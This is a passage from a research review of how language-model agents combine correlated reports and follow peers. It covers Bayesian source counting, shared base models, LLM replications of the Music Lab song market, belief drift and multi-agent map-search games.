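A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the odds from 377:1 to 9.5:1. Adding more peers would hardly help, because their agreement can only show what the source said, and the source is wrong about one time in ten. Dietrich and List (2004) made the same point about juries. If all the jurors rely on one body of evidence, adding jurors no longer makes the right verdict almost certain.

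The formula in the first section overestimates the effective number of votes here. At a correlation of 0.3, it gives 2.5 independent votes for seven peers, but when all seven agree, their evidence is equivalent to about 1.7 votes. The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, but only approximate for choices between two answers.

### Exact answers at four levels of dependence

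Shao and colleagues tested whether models make this calculation correctly. In each of 2,976 cases, a hidden fact was either 0 or 1, with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that it was 1. Two independent sources issued three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the correlation between reports from one source was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt included all these figures, an explanation of how the reports arose and the source of each one. The researchers compared the model's probability with the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

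Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1 independent reports as the correlation rises through its four levels. If the reports split two to one, they count as one report at every correlation below 1, because the dissenting report cancels one of the other two, so the correlation matters only when all three agree.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities within 0.001 of the exact answer in 2,974 and 2,975 of the 2,976 cases, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation, treating them as 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent reports. The last figure is for full correlation, where the second and third reports add nothing. Two older open models did worse at that level. Qwen2.5 32B counted the three reports as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B counted them as 5.5, so a repeated report moved both models further than three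 independent reports should have.

Correlation neglect does not explain all of this, since Haiku also gave too much weight to reports that were independent. GPT-6 Luna gave them too little. More than half of its answers repeated the starting probability, and at the two middle levels it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves. In a test that used only copied reports, this underweighting might have been mistaken for correct discounting of copies.

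Opus and Sol may have done better because they reasoned before answering. Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning stage switched off, although they could still write out some working. In a later run on 998 of the cases, the researchers asked for an answer with no visible reasoning. Haiku's average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75. The two runs were done at different times, so the change in prompt may not be the only cause.

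Few prompts in real systems state how strongly an agent's sources are correlated. When the researchers withheld the correlations and described the dependence in words, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Neither model could have known the exact answer, so a mismatch was not in itself an error. Opus still came close. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, it counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 instead of 1.70. But the prompts revealed which reports shared a source, so the experiment does not show how well a model would notice the connection unaided.

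### Telling a model to count each source once

To prevent double counting, Shao and colleagues told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. This rule is correct when the later reports are copies, but it discards four of the six reports when all of them are independent. In that case, if all six reports are 1 and the starting odds are even, the correct probability of 1 is 97.6%, but the rule gives 77.5%.

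The rule can reverse the overall evidence from a source. If a source's first report is 0 and its next two are 1, the three together favour 1 by the weight of one report, but the rule counts them as one report for 0.

The table shows the typical distance from the exact answer in percentage points (the root mean square error, calculated from the published figures). The first three error columns come from rules that a program follows exactly, and the last two come from Haiku's answers.

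| Correlation | Count every report | Count the earliest from each source | Give each source's majority one vote | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku told to count the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Haiku usually followed the instruction, so its answers had the same errors as the rule. They became much more accurate when the reports were fully correlated, where its own answers had been poor, and less accurate when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol always followed the instruction. With independent reports, their typical error rose from less than one point to 21 because they had replaced a correct calculation with a worse one.

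At zero correlation, Luna's answer matched the rule in only one of the 415 cases where the rule called for something other than the starting probability. Its typical error still fell from 28 points to 25 with the instruction, because its departures from the rule tended to be toward the exact answer. Checking whether a model follows the instruction therefore doesn't show whether the instruction improves its accuracy. A designer can measure accuracy with and without the instruction on any set of questions with known answers, even if nobody knows how strongly the sources are correlated.

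At every correlation below 1, giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, is a better rule than keeping the earliest report. The researchers calculated the one-vote rule's errors but did not test it as an instruction. They did test a milder note stating that copies add nothing and that the value of further original reports depends on how they arose. The note did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it helped little where it was most needed. At full correlation, it reduced Haiku's typical error only from 18 points to 17.

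*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a plainer kind of repetition. As Shao and colleagues describe it, models combined evidence from independent sensors, and some messages restated earlier ones. Bayes' rule again gives an exact answer, and a verbatim copy should have no effect on it. The study also used summaries written by models, whose effect has no exact correct value because a summary may omit or add something. Some prompts stated where each message came from, which had the side effect of reducing the influence of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. For comparison, one report from a source that is right 65% of the time should move the log-odds by 0.62. A warning about copies can thus make models give genuine evidence too little weight, though the effect here was small.

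Models that recognise a common origin may still fail to account for it. Shao and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues (2026) in which models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several publications from one clinical trial, and did not always use the connection when they identified it. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models rejected a wrong solution and then adopted it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) reports that Schuster and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly released models and found that repeating a claim could reverse their preference for the more credible source.

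### Number, origin and wording

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a program that combines agents' answers cannot always identify copies by looking for reports that resemble each other. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many.) Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, both choose A. The probability of A is 70% if the second copied the first and 84.5% if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in at least one of them.

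Bara then ran experiments that separated the effects of the number of reports, the number of original documents and the similarity of the wording. Repeated runs of one small Claude model read short invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and used arithmetic to estimate the total. Each memo differed from the true revenue by a random amount, so even a perfect reader would have been slightly wrong. Formulas, not language models, combined the estimates, so the results measure how informative the agents' reports are together but don't show how another agent would interpret them.

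In the first experiment, all the reports came from one memo. A formula that treated the reports as independent gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. For a second formula, which allowed for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%. The next experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos from one to 16. The first formula's rate rose from 40.0% to 92.7%, and it performed as well as the second formula when each report had its own memo, so the number of reports did no harm in that case.

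Bara had also checked the formulas in a simulation that used random numbers in place of agents. The success rate of the formula that assumed independence fell from 94.9% with one report to 38.1% with 32. These figures depend on the simulation's settings and don't measure how language models behave.

In the last experiment with real agents, four reports came from either one memo or four, and their explanations used either similar or different vocabulary. A program grouped the explanations by similarity and counted each group as one source. Changing the vocabulary changed the number of groups by 1.43 on average. Going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

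The second result was nearly inevitable, because Bara had replaced the agents' explanations with stock phrases that contained nothing from the memos, so the program could not use them to detect the origin. Bara calls the design an artificial stress test, and it shows that similar wording can mislead such a program badly. Evidence from news reports is more realistic. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* compared rewritten articles with independent reports of the same event, and found that standard measures of similarity rated the independent reports nearly as close to the original as the rewrites. Two reporters who witness the same event will describe many of the same things.

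### Agents built on the same model

Agents with separate documents can still make the same mistakes. Agents built on the same base model learned from the same text and went through the same later training, so they tend to misread a passage or misremember a fact in the same way. Giving them different roles does little to change this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* calls the result "confabulation consensus", in which several agents repeat the same unsupported reasoning and settle on a plausible wrong answer.

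Among Bara's agents, runs of the same model that read the same memo had reading errors with a correlation of 0.719. Averaging 32 estimates reduced the variance of the error by only 18% compared with a single estimate, whereas independent reading errors should have reduced it by about 65%. All the reports also shared the memo's own error, which brings the overall correlation between two reports to about 0.81. At that correlation, 32 reports provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

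The estimate comes from one small model and one kind of arithmetic. Bara introduced the correlation only after a simpler formula had failed, but estimated it from separate memos. With the correlation included in the formula, the range contained the true revenue 94% to 95% of the time, regardless of the number of reports.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) had 13 agents built on five base models answer multiple-choice exam questions. The largest group, six agents built on Llama 3.2, was right 43% to 49% of the time. Four agents built on Qwen2.5 were right 76% to 83% of the time, but the Llama group could outvote them. Methods that rate an agent's reliability by how often other agents agree with it ranked the Llama group as the most reliable.

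Berti-Equille then reduced the weight of agents that shared a base model, so that each group counted as roughly one vote. On 160 questions, this method was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote. On 10,000 questions, the advantage was smaller (70.7% compared with 67.4%).

However, the method has the same weakness as the instruction to count each source once. In 2,852 smaller combinations of agents, it helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when that group was the strongest. A group of related agents deserves less weight than its size would give it, but it may still deserve more than one inaccurate outsider. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two situations apart without knowing some of the correct answers. With 20 known answers, choosing the most accurate agent beat every method of combining answers on three of the four sets of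 questions.

Another option is to examine the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* proposes a system that finds the steps where the agents' arguments diverge and has another model compare the evidence there. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, so that a majority vote would always fail, the system chose the right answer 65% of the time on one set of maths problems and 82% on another. Across all the problems in the main tests, it beat a majority vote by about three percentage points on average.

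### Agreement without any copying

Agents that never see one another's choices can still act alike because they read the same things. Song (2026) tested this in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* with trading agents that look up documents before acting. The agents traded on past minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices and could not communicate. They had identical market data and risk limits, and only the share of retrieved documents they had in common varied.

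The average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them. No agent could have copied another, so this is not herding in the sense of making a choice because others made it, though Song calls it herding and an observer who saw only the trades might too. It doesn't require any agent to make a mistake either, since agents that draw sensible conclusions from the same documents should often agree. It can still be bad for the group, as the agents' combined positions became more volatile when the overlap grew, and average profits did not consistently improve. Hansen and Lee had warned that this could happen when institutions use AI to interpret the same news.

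These results also mean that an experiment on copying must give agents the same documents in the independent baseline as when they can see their peers. If agents read different documents when alone but shared ones in the group, some of the added agreement will come from the shared documents, and the experimenter will mistake it for a response to peers.

Having another model make the final decision doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. Several agents can give different explanations that all depend on one unchecked connection, and their common source becomes harder to see once they summarise and pass on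 each other's reports. The study suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A later agent could then check whether matching reports rest on separate findings or the same one.

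## Song markets in which agents see what earlier agents chose

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter fixed the peers' answers in advance, so one agent's mistake couldn't influence the next agent. When later agents see each earlier choice, a small early lead can grow until it determines the group's outcome. Sociologists studied this process in artificial song markets long before anyone studied it with language models.

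### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment now known as Music Lab. The researchers showed 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to hear, rated them and could download them. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

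In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. A song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts measured its appeal.

Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the counts also set the order of the list. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people an inverted version of the songs' true popularity, and most songs' false popularity became real over time.

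These results suggest that early luck can last. However, van de Rijt (2019) argued in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that groups usually recover. For an inferior song to hold its lead, later choosers must pick it at least as often as earlier ones did. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick A. If the next choosers settle halfway between their own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them will pick A. That lowers A's share of all choices, so later choosers feel less pull towards A, and its lead keeps shrinking.

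When van de Rijt reanalysed Music Lab, he found that songs' popularity had largely moved back towards their appeal during the experiments and still seemed to be doing so when they ended. He found the same tendency in urn games, where people gave earlier guesses too little weight for a wrong one to keep spreading. This loses individuals money but protects the group from persistent errors. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also reported experimental evidence that social influence need not make markets unpredictable.

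### The same market with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Music Lab for 13 language models. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular, and presented only their titles and lyrics. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles from the list, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each song to others. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent began.

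Each model populated 17 worlds:

- One independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents under weak influence, which saw the counts beside titles in random order.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents under strong influence, which saw the counts beside titles sorted from most to least recommended.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Agents never exchanged messages, and each acted only once. Those that were shown counts saw them when picking titles and again when deciding what to recommend.

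### Divergence, unpredictability and self-correction

This example illustrates the study's main measures with three songs and invented numbers. Each row gives the songs' shares of all recommendations in one world.

| World | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Influence world 1 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Influence world 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Divergence measures how far an influence world has moved from the independent world. The study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all songs of

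share in the influence world × log(share in the influence world ÷ share in the independent world)

The divergence is zero when the two worlds match. With natural logarithms, it is 0.27 in both influence worlds above. World 1 exaggerates the agents' own preferences without changing the order of the songs, while world 2 reverses those preferences. A high divergence therefore does not mean that the wrong song won.

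Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from one another. For each song, the researchers take the difference in its share between two worlds, then average over all songs and all pairs of worlds. In the example, the differences are 65, 20 and 45 percentage points, an average of 43. If both worlds had ended with world 1's shares, unpredictability would be zero but divergence would be unchanged.

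To measure self-correction, the researchers rank the songs by the recommendations they received in each half of an influence world and correlate each ranking with the one from the independent world. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. If world 2 gave songs A, B and C 5%, 20% and 75% of recommendations in its first half and 35%, 40% and 25% in its second, the correlation would rise from −1 to 0.5. This world would be correcting itself, although song C would still have the largest total.

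### How far the models followed the counts

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices when they saw the counts. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. The multiple is smaller under strong influence mainly because people responded so much to the sorted list. The published ratios imply that sorting the list nearly quadrupled people's divergence, while it raised the models' by 65%.

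The averages combine five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with eight other models. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under weak influence, the reasoning models were at about five times the human level and the others at about twelve times. Under strong influence, the reasoning models were at about 1.7 times the human level and the others at about five times. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B was at more than eight times that level.

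Unpredictability shows a similar split. The published averages are hard to interpret because each of the 48 songs has a small share, but multiplying them by 24 gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to make two worlds match. Under strong influence, this was about 70% for the non-reasoning models and 37% for the reasoning models. In the independent condition, two random halves of the same world differed by about 7%. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people, but under strong influence three reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) were slightly more predictable.

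Models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation just misses conventional statistical significance. The reasoning models also scored much higher on the index, averaging 32 against 11 for the other models, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability in these data.

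Individual models give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which does not, have nearly equal capability scores. Under strong influence, the songs' shares correlated with their shares in the independent world at 0.63 for R1 and 0.32 for V3.1, which suggests that reasoning helps. However, GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, reached only 0.39, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.67 without reasoning.

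Hashemi and colleagues also tested how much the first 30 agents' choices determined later ones. The table shows the correlation between a song's share among those 30 agents and its share among later agents, and the correlation between songs' final shares and their shares in the independent world.

| Population | Match with independent world, weak | Match with independent world, strong | First 30 and later agents, weak | First 30 and later agents, strong |
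|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Agents with similar tastes would agree even without copying, so a high correlation between early and later agents doesn't prove copying. But if agents had no influence on one another, the choices of 1,440 independent agents should predict later choices better than those of the first 30 agents. The first 30 predicted them better in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. In Gemma 3 4B, later agents almost exactly reproduced the early recommendations. Their choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents and 0.12 with those of the independent agents.

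Under strong influence, the reasoning models did better than people on the table's other measure, how closely final shares matched independent preferences.

### Leads that lasted

Among people, popularity came to match appeal more closely in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The correlation between the two rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues call these lasting gaps between popularity and appeal runaway cascades. They use "cascade" more loosely than the models of 1992 do, since the agents still gave their own preferences some weight. Popularity remained positively correlated with independent choices in every population.

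One possible reason a world's ranking doesn't improve is that it already matches the independent ranking. Several reasoning models stayed fairly close to their independent rankings throughout, so a change near zero doesn't indicate a problem in those models.

The worlds may also have been too short. In the earlier example with two songs, 95% of the first choosers pick A, though only 15% would choose it alone. Suppose A has that 95% share after 30 choosers, and each later chooser gives a fixed weight to A's popularity and the rest to its own preference. By the 720th chooser, A will have about 31% of all choices if the weight on popularity is 50%, and still about 73% if the weight is 90%.

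A's lead will eventually disappear in both cases, but halving it takes four times as many choices at a weight of 50% and about a thousand times as many at 90%. A market of 720 agents is too small to show whether a lead is permanent or shrinking very slowly, and the researchers say that correction might occur over longer sequences. The difference hardly matters for a system that will only run a few hundred agents.

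### Whether the agents should have followed

A rational agent in this market might well have followed the counts. It picked its four songs knowing only their titles, while the counts came from agents that had read the lyrics. Its task was to find songs to recommend to others, so what others had recommended was relevant evidence. The agent was in much the same position as Banerjee's diner, who can see how full two restaurants are but hasn't tasted the food. If every agent reads only the songs that are already popular, they may all miss good songs with dull titles, even though no agent has made a mistake.

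However, the counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they omit how many agents read each song. Suppose that half of song X's readers recommend it, and 80% of song Y's readers recommend it. If 40 agents have read X and 10 have read Y, X has 20 recommendations and Y has 8, so the worse song appears far ahead. An agent that understands the market should realise that songs near the top of the list have had more readers, and discount their lead. Taking the counts at face value resembles the mistake of counting copies as independent evidence. The published measures record only the total recommendations, so they don't show whether the models took the counts at face value.

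The independent world is also an imperfect standard of quality. Agents there chose what to read from titles in random order, so a song needed an attractive title to receive any recommendations. If the counts helped later agents find better lyrics behind plain titles, the influence world would differ from the independent one because its results were better. The large differences between parallel worlds suggest that chance mattered more than any such improvement, since eight very different results cannot all be the best. But if many of the songs are about equally good, it matters little which of them becomes popular.

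The prompts also don't specify a payoff. An agent gains nothing by reading a song it likes and loses nothing by following the crowd, so nobody can calculate the payoff of contradicting an agent's own preference, and the rational expectations test doesn't apply. An experimenter could address this by having agents read all 48 lyrics without counts and rate them according to their assigned tastes, then checking whether agents that see counts pick songs they would have rated higher or lower.

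Under strong influence, the most popular songs came first, so a model that prefers titles near the top would appear to follow popularity. In the independent world, most models picked titles about equally often from every position, although Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini leaned slightly towards the top. People leaned towards it much more, perhaps because reading 48 titles is tedious. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may therefore come from reluctance to scroll, which would mean that the models herd even more, relative to people, than it appears. The researchers suggest testing the effect of position directly by putting the least popular songs first. Position can't explain the results under weak influence, where every agent saw a different random order.

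Hashemi and colleagues compare the agents with people only qualitatively. People listened to songs, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded some, while the agents read lyrics, always picked four and made recommendations.

Part of the ninefold difference could also come from how divergence is measured, because the models started with more concentrated tastes. On a scale where 0 means that all songs have equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song has everything, inequality in the independent world was 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. Some songs must therefore have had very small shares in the models' independent worlds, and divergence rises sharply when such a song becomes a hit. A song that takes 20% of recommendations adds about 0.46 to divergence if its independent share was 2%, but 0.92 if it was 0.2%. This effect does not explain the gap between the two kinds of model,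 because the reasoning models had more concentrated tastes but diverged less.

### What the parallel worlds establish

The experiment shows that seeing other agents' choices changed what these populations chose, which is herding as this report uses the term. Within each model, the worlds had the same songs, prompts and method of creating agents, and the weak-influence worlds differed from the independent world only in the counts agents saw. Those counts came from the agents' own recommendations, so scripted peers can't explain the effect.

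It also shows that the result depended on accidents early in the sequence, which experiments with a fixed set of peers cannot reveal. A designer who ran such a system once would see a clear winner and might take it for the models' considered preference. Running it eight times would reveal the dependence on early accidents, and the designer would not need to decide whether any single agent was irrational.

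The finding held up in two checks. Reducing the randomness of the non-reasoning models' answers did not weaken the effect. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four made the outcome only slightly more repeatable. Average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but two worlds still differed in about 48% of their recommendations, down from 57%.

Models almost never herded in the trading game, which seems to contradict these results. Either of two differences between the experiments could explain this. Traders had to infer what a purchase implied about someone else's signal, while the song prompts described each count as the number of times a song had been recommended. Traders also had a numerical signal of their own, while the song agents had only a title and an assigned taste.

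It is still possible that the numbers attract a model's attention regardless of what they stand for, as repeated answers with no speaker attached did in Hu and Qu's experiment. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all of its reasoning records, which suggests that it at least understood what the counts meant. A control with random catalogue numbers beside the titles would show how much of the effect depends on that understanding.

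The researchers can identify herding only by comparison with the independent world. If most agents in a large group joined a cyberattack, for example, we could not tell whether they had herded without knowing how many would have attacked on their own.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Testing a single agent may be enough to predict whether a whole population will herd. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* measured how often an agent built on the small Mistral 7B model shared a political post when some of its contacts had shared it. The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers, then used the resulting frequencies to predict what would happen in networks of 1,000 agents.

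The calculation has to allow for repeated decisions, because an agent decides again each time another contact shares the post. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.3 when two have and 0.6 when three have. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.25, so the chance that it shares at some point is about 0.75.

The predictions closely matched full simulations with a language model at every point in the network. They also closely matched the number of initial sharers a post needed before it spread to most agents. The predictions failed when they relied only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

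Whether this difference is sensible depends on why the other contacts haven't shared the post. If they probably haven't seen it, 20 sharers are better evidence of its worth than two. If they saw it and declined, 80 refusals against 20 endorsements should discourage an agent more than 8 against 2. The prompt reports only that some of the agent's contacts support the post, and it describes the agent as a user who tries to maximise engagement. Such an agent has good reason to share posts that are already popular, so these cascades are weak evidence of irrational copying.

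The method could be useful for judging rationality. The rational expectations test requires a measured response of this kind and a measure of how often the crowd is right. An experimenter who had both could tell from a single agent whether it follows too readily and how that would affect a group. The method could also be used to check Van de Rijt's condition, by testing whether an inferior option's popularity makes agents choose it at least as often as before. But measuring one post for up to 155 contacts took about two million queries, and agents with memories or distinct personalities would require more.

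### Agents that drift when asked again

Classical theories of consensus assume that each person moves to a weighted average of the opinions they hear. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this assumption on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. He inserted a level of confidence that a claim was true into the conversation, as if the model had stated it earlier, then showed the model a peer's confidence and measured its revised confidence. He used 45 claims, seven confidence levels for both the model and the peer, and four wordings of the peer's message.

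In 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, the revised confidence fell outside the range between the model's own confidence and its peer's, which no average of the two could do. When the two clearly differed, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's confidence.

These updates break the averaging rule, but a rational agent would sometimes break it too. Suppose an agent gives a claim a 5% chance of being true and its peer gives it 35%, so both think it is probably false. If they started from even odds and have separate evidence, the agent should combine the evidence and end up near 3%, which is outside the range between their estimates and further from the peer's. Under these assumptions, a perfect Bayesian agent would leave the range in 18 of the study's 49 combinations of confidence levels, or 37%. Six of the eight models did so in 34% to 47% of cases, but these rates don't show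 whether they left it in the right cases. The Bayesian agent would move away from a clearly different peer in only one of 28 combinations, less often than any of the models did.

The study's control trials are its most useful feature for the question of copying. In these trials, Dhayalkar asked the models to reconsider their estimates without showing them any peer, and they often changed their confidence anyway. When he measured the updates against this drift, the share outside the range fell to between 4% and 38%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 41% to 4%, so most of this model's seemingly strange responses to peers were responses to being asked again.

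Small drifts like this can add up. Dhayalkar fitted a formula to each model's measured updates and used it to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations usually came to believe false claims. Results from groups of 12 real agents broadly matched the simulations. However, these population tests used only two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. They are therefore weak evidence of how often such groups go wrong.

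In the simulations, the shape of the network also explained almost nothing about where a population's opinion ended up. The network mattered a great deal in the study of shared posts, where the number of contacts could change an agent's response. It could not do so in Dhayalkar's populations, because each agent read one neighbour's opinion at a time and its prompt never mentioned how many neighbours it had. His result applies to groups that talk in pairs, though the paper's title claims more.

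These populations converge on a belief as their members exchange opinions, but this may not be herding. If the models raise their confidence whenever someone asks again, they might have reached the same belief without hearing from anyone. The control covers only single updates, so it doesn't test this for a whole population. A comparison with a matching group of agents that reconsider eight times without seeing a peer would show how much of the agreement came from the exchange. The song market doesn't have this problem because each agent chooses only once.

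## Search tasks in which copying can be checked against reward

The song market gave no reward for a good choice, so its results couldn't show whether following the crowd helped. In a search task, agents look for the best of many options over several rounds and earn points for each choice, so researchers can test directly whether copying is justified. If it is, agents that copy should earn more than agents that don't, and each agent should copy when doing so would earn it more points than relying on its own discoveries. The rational expectations test similarly uses the payoff of contradicting one's own signal, but it covers a single choice, while a searcher also has to decide whether to keep looking.

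### Sixteen agents on one map

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) uses a game that Mason and Watts ran with people in 2012. Sixteen agents search a map of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Each cell is worth a hidden number of points between 0 and 100, and only one cell is worth 100. In every round, all agents choose a cell at the same time and earn its points. Each agent sees every cell its three neighbours have tried and the points each one gave. The goal is to earn as many points as possible over the whole game.

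The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with one of two prompts. The default prompt gave no instruction about the first move, and the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. The random-start prompt added a sentence telling them to pick their first cell at random.

For comparison, the study ran two search algorithms on the same maps. After each round, they used all the payoffs they had observed, their own and their neighbours', to estimate every cell's payoff and the uncertainty of each estimate. One algorithm chose the cell with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far. The other added a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and chose the cell with the highest total. The study also used data from 29 sessions of the original experiment with people, who had played on different maps.

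A move counts as a copy if it lands within three cells of any neighbour's position in the previous round. The ranges in the table cover easy, moderate and hard maps, and both algorithms.

| Player | Moves that count as copies | Correlation between copying and payoff | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which the group found a payoff of 99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 77% | 0.25 | 84–91 | 25–54% |
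| Random-start model | 86% | 0.42 | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Search algorithms | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

Chance can't explain the copying rates. Only 29 of the map's 10,201 cells lie within three cells of a given position, so an agent that moved at random would count as copying one of its three neighbours less than 1% of the time.

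A high copying rate does not indicate whether the copying was sensible. The algorithms copied almost as often as the default model and earned more. The random-start model copied the most of any player and also earned more than the default model.

The correlations are more informative, because they relate how often each agent copied to how much it earned. They were weakest for the default model, and He and colleagues take this as a sign that the model moves to where its neighbours are without giving enough weight to what those neighbours earned there.

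However, the correlations rest on a measure that can count independent choices as copying. If two neighbours find the highest point separately and stay there, each counts as copying the other in every later round. The algorithms were programmed to stay once they had found a payoff of 100, so success made them look like copiers, which probably inflates their correlation. The default agents all started in the same cell, so an agent that stayed near its starting point in the second round also counted as a copier, whatever it earned, which probably lowers their correlation.

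The correlation between copying and reward can also be weak when every agent copies the right neighbour. If the best cell anyone has found gives a reward of only 80, agents that gather there will copy a lot and get moderate rewards. In roughly half to three-quarters of their games, the default groups never found a reward of 99 or more, so poor exploration may explain much of the result.

The game allows a better test. A cell's payoff never changes, so an agent that moves to a neighbour's exact cell knows what payoff it will get. An analyst could count how often the copied cell had a higher payoff than the best cell the agent had found itself. The study doesn't report this count, but others could calculate it from the data the researchers have released.

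The random start raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst of the eight networks tested. When all 16 agents start in the same cell, they learn nothing new from their neighbours' first results, so copying a neighbour is worthwhile only once that neighbour has searched elsewhere.

The study had no independent baseline, so it can't show whether seeing neighbours helped the model at all.

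### Who pays for the searching

Copying the best known option can be right for an agent and still hold back its group. Suppose an agent and its three neighbours all know a cell that gives 85 points a round, and ten rounds remain. The agent could instead try a new cell that gives either 100 or 40. Success would gain the agent 15 extra points in each of the ten rounds, while failure would lose it 45 points once. The agent gains on average if the chance of success is above 23%. But if it succeeds, its neighbours can also move to the new cell and gain 15 points each in the remaining nine rounds. When their gains are included, the group gains on average if the chance of success is above 7.5%.

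Between 7.5% and 23%, each agent does best by staying put, although the four would earn more if one of them searched. This is another form of Banerjee's herd externality.

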